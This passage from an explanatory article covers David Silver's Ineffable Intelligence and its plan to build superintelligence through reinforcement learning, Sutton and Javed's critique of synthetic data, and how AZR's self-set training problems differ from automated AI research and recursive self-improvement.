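Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Fortune (2026), he has long argued that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed investment, and later hired three people who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud.

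Silver told WIRED in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that the system should discover "new forms of science or technology or government or economics for itself". Huang and Lin describe the plan for Sequoia Capital, an investor, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The "superlearner" would start with basic motor skills, without pretraining or human examples to imitate, and learn from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it".

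The plan would remove the human text that AZR depends on. One reason this might help, according to Schaul, is that language models start with broad abilities but may be less efficient at learning beyond them than systems like AlphaZero that start from nothing. But someone has to build the world the system learns in. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that works out the laws of physics for itself, but in a simulation it could discover only the laws its programmers had included. To learn anything new about real physics, it would need real measurements.

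Sutton makes a similar objection to artificial practice. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which also wants agents to learn from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding will always be approximate and must be updated continually. Both criticisms apply to AZR, which practises entirely on synthetic problems and stops learning when training ends.

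Silver and Sutton agree that AI should learn from experience, but their positions do not amount to an endorsement of AZR. AlphaZero, for example, learned from experience without writing its own problems.

### Automated AI research is a separate idea

AZR's training changes only the model's parameters. The reward formulas, the three problem types and the rule for updating the model all stay as people wrote them. An AI system that automated AI research could change any of these, or replace the whole method.

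*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. Self-set problems fit most naturally under the first, as a source of data, while automated AI research is a form of recursive self-improvement.

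Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which blurs the distinction. Schaul applies it to any system that improves by feeding its outputs back in as inputs. AZR fits this definition because its proposer reads problems that the model wrote earlier. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, applies the term to a system that learns better ways of learning, which AZR does not do. He adds that full recursive self-improvement would also need hardware that improves itself.

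Automated AI research and training on self-set problems could each succeed without the other. An automated researcher might find a better way to train on human text, and a model like AZR could keep improving without changing its training code. The two could also be combined, with an automated researcher testing thousands of ways to reward a model for the problems it proposes. But progress in automating AI research would not by itself be evidence that models learn well from problems they set themselves.
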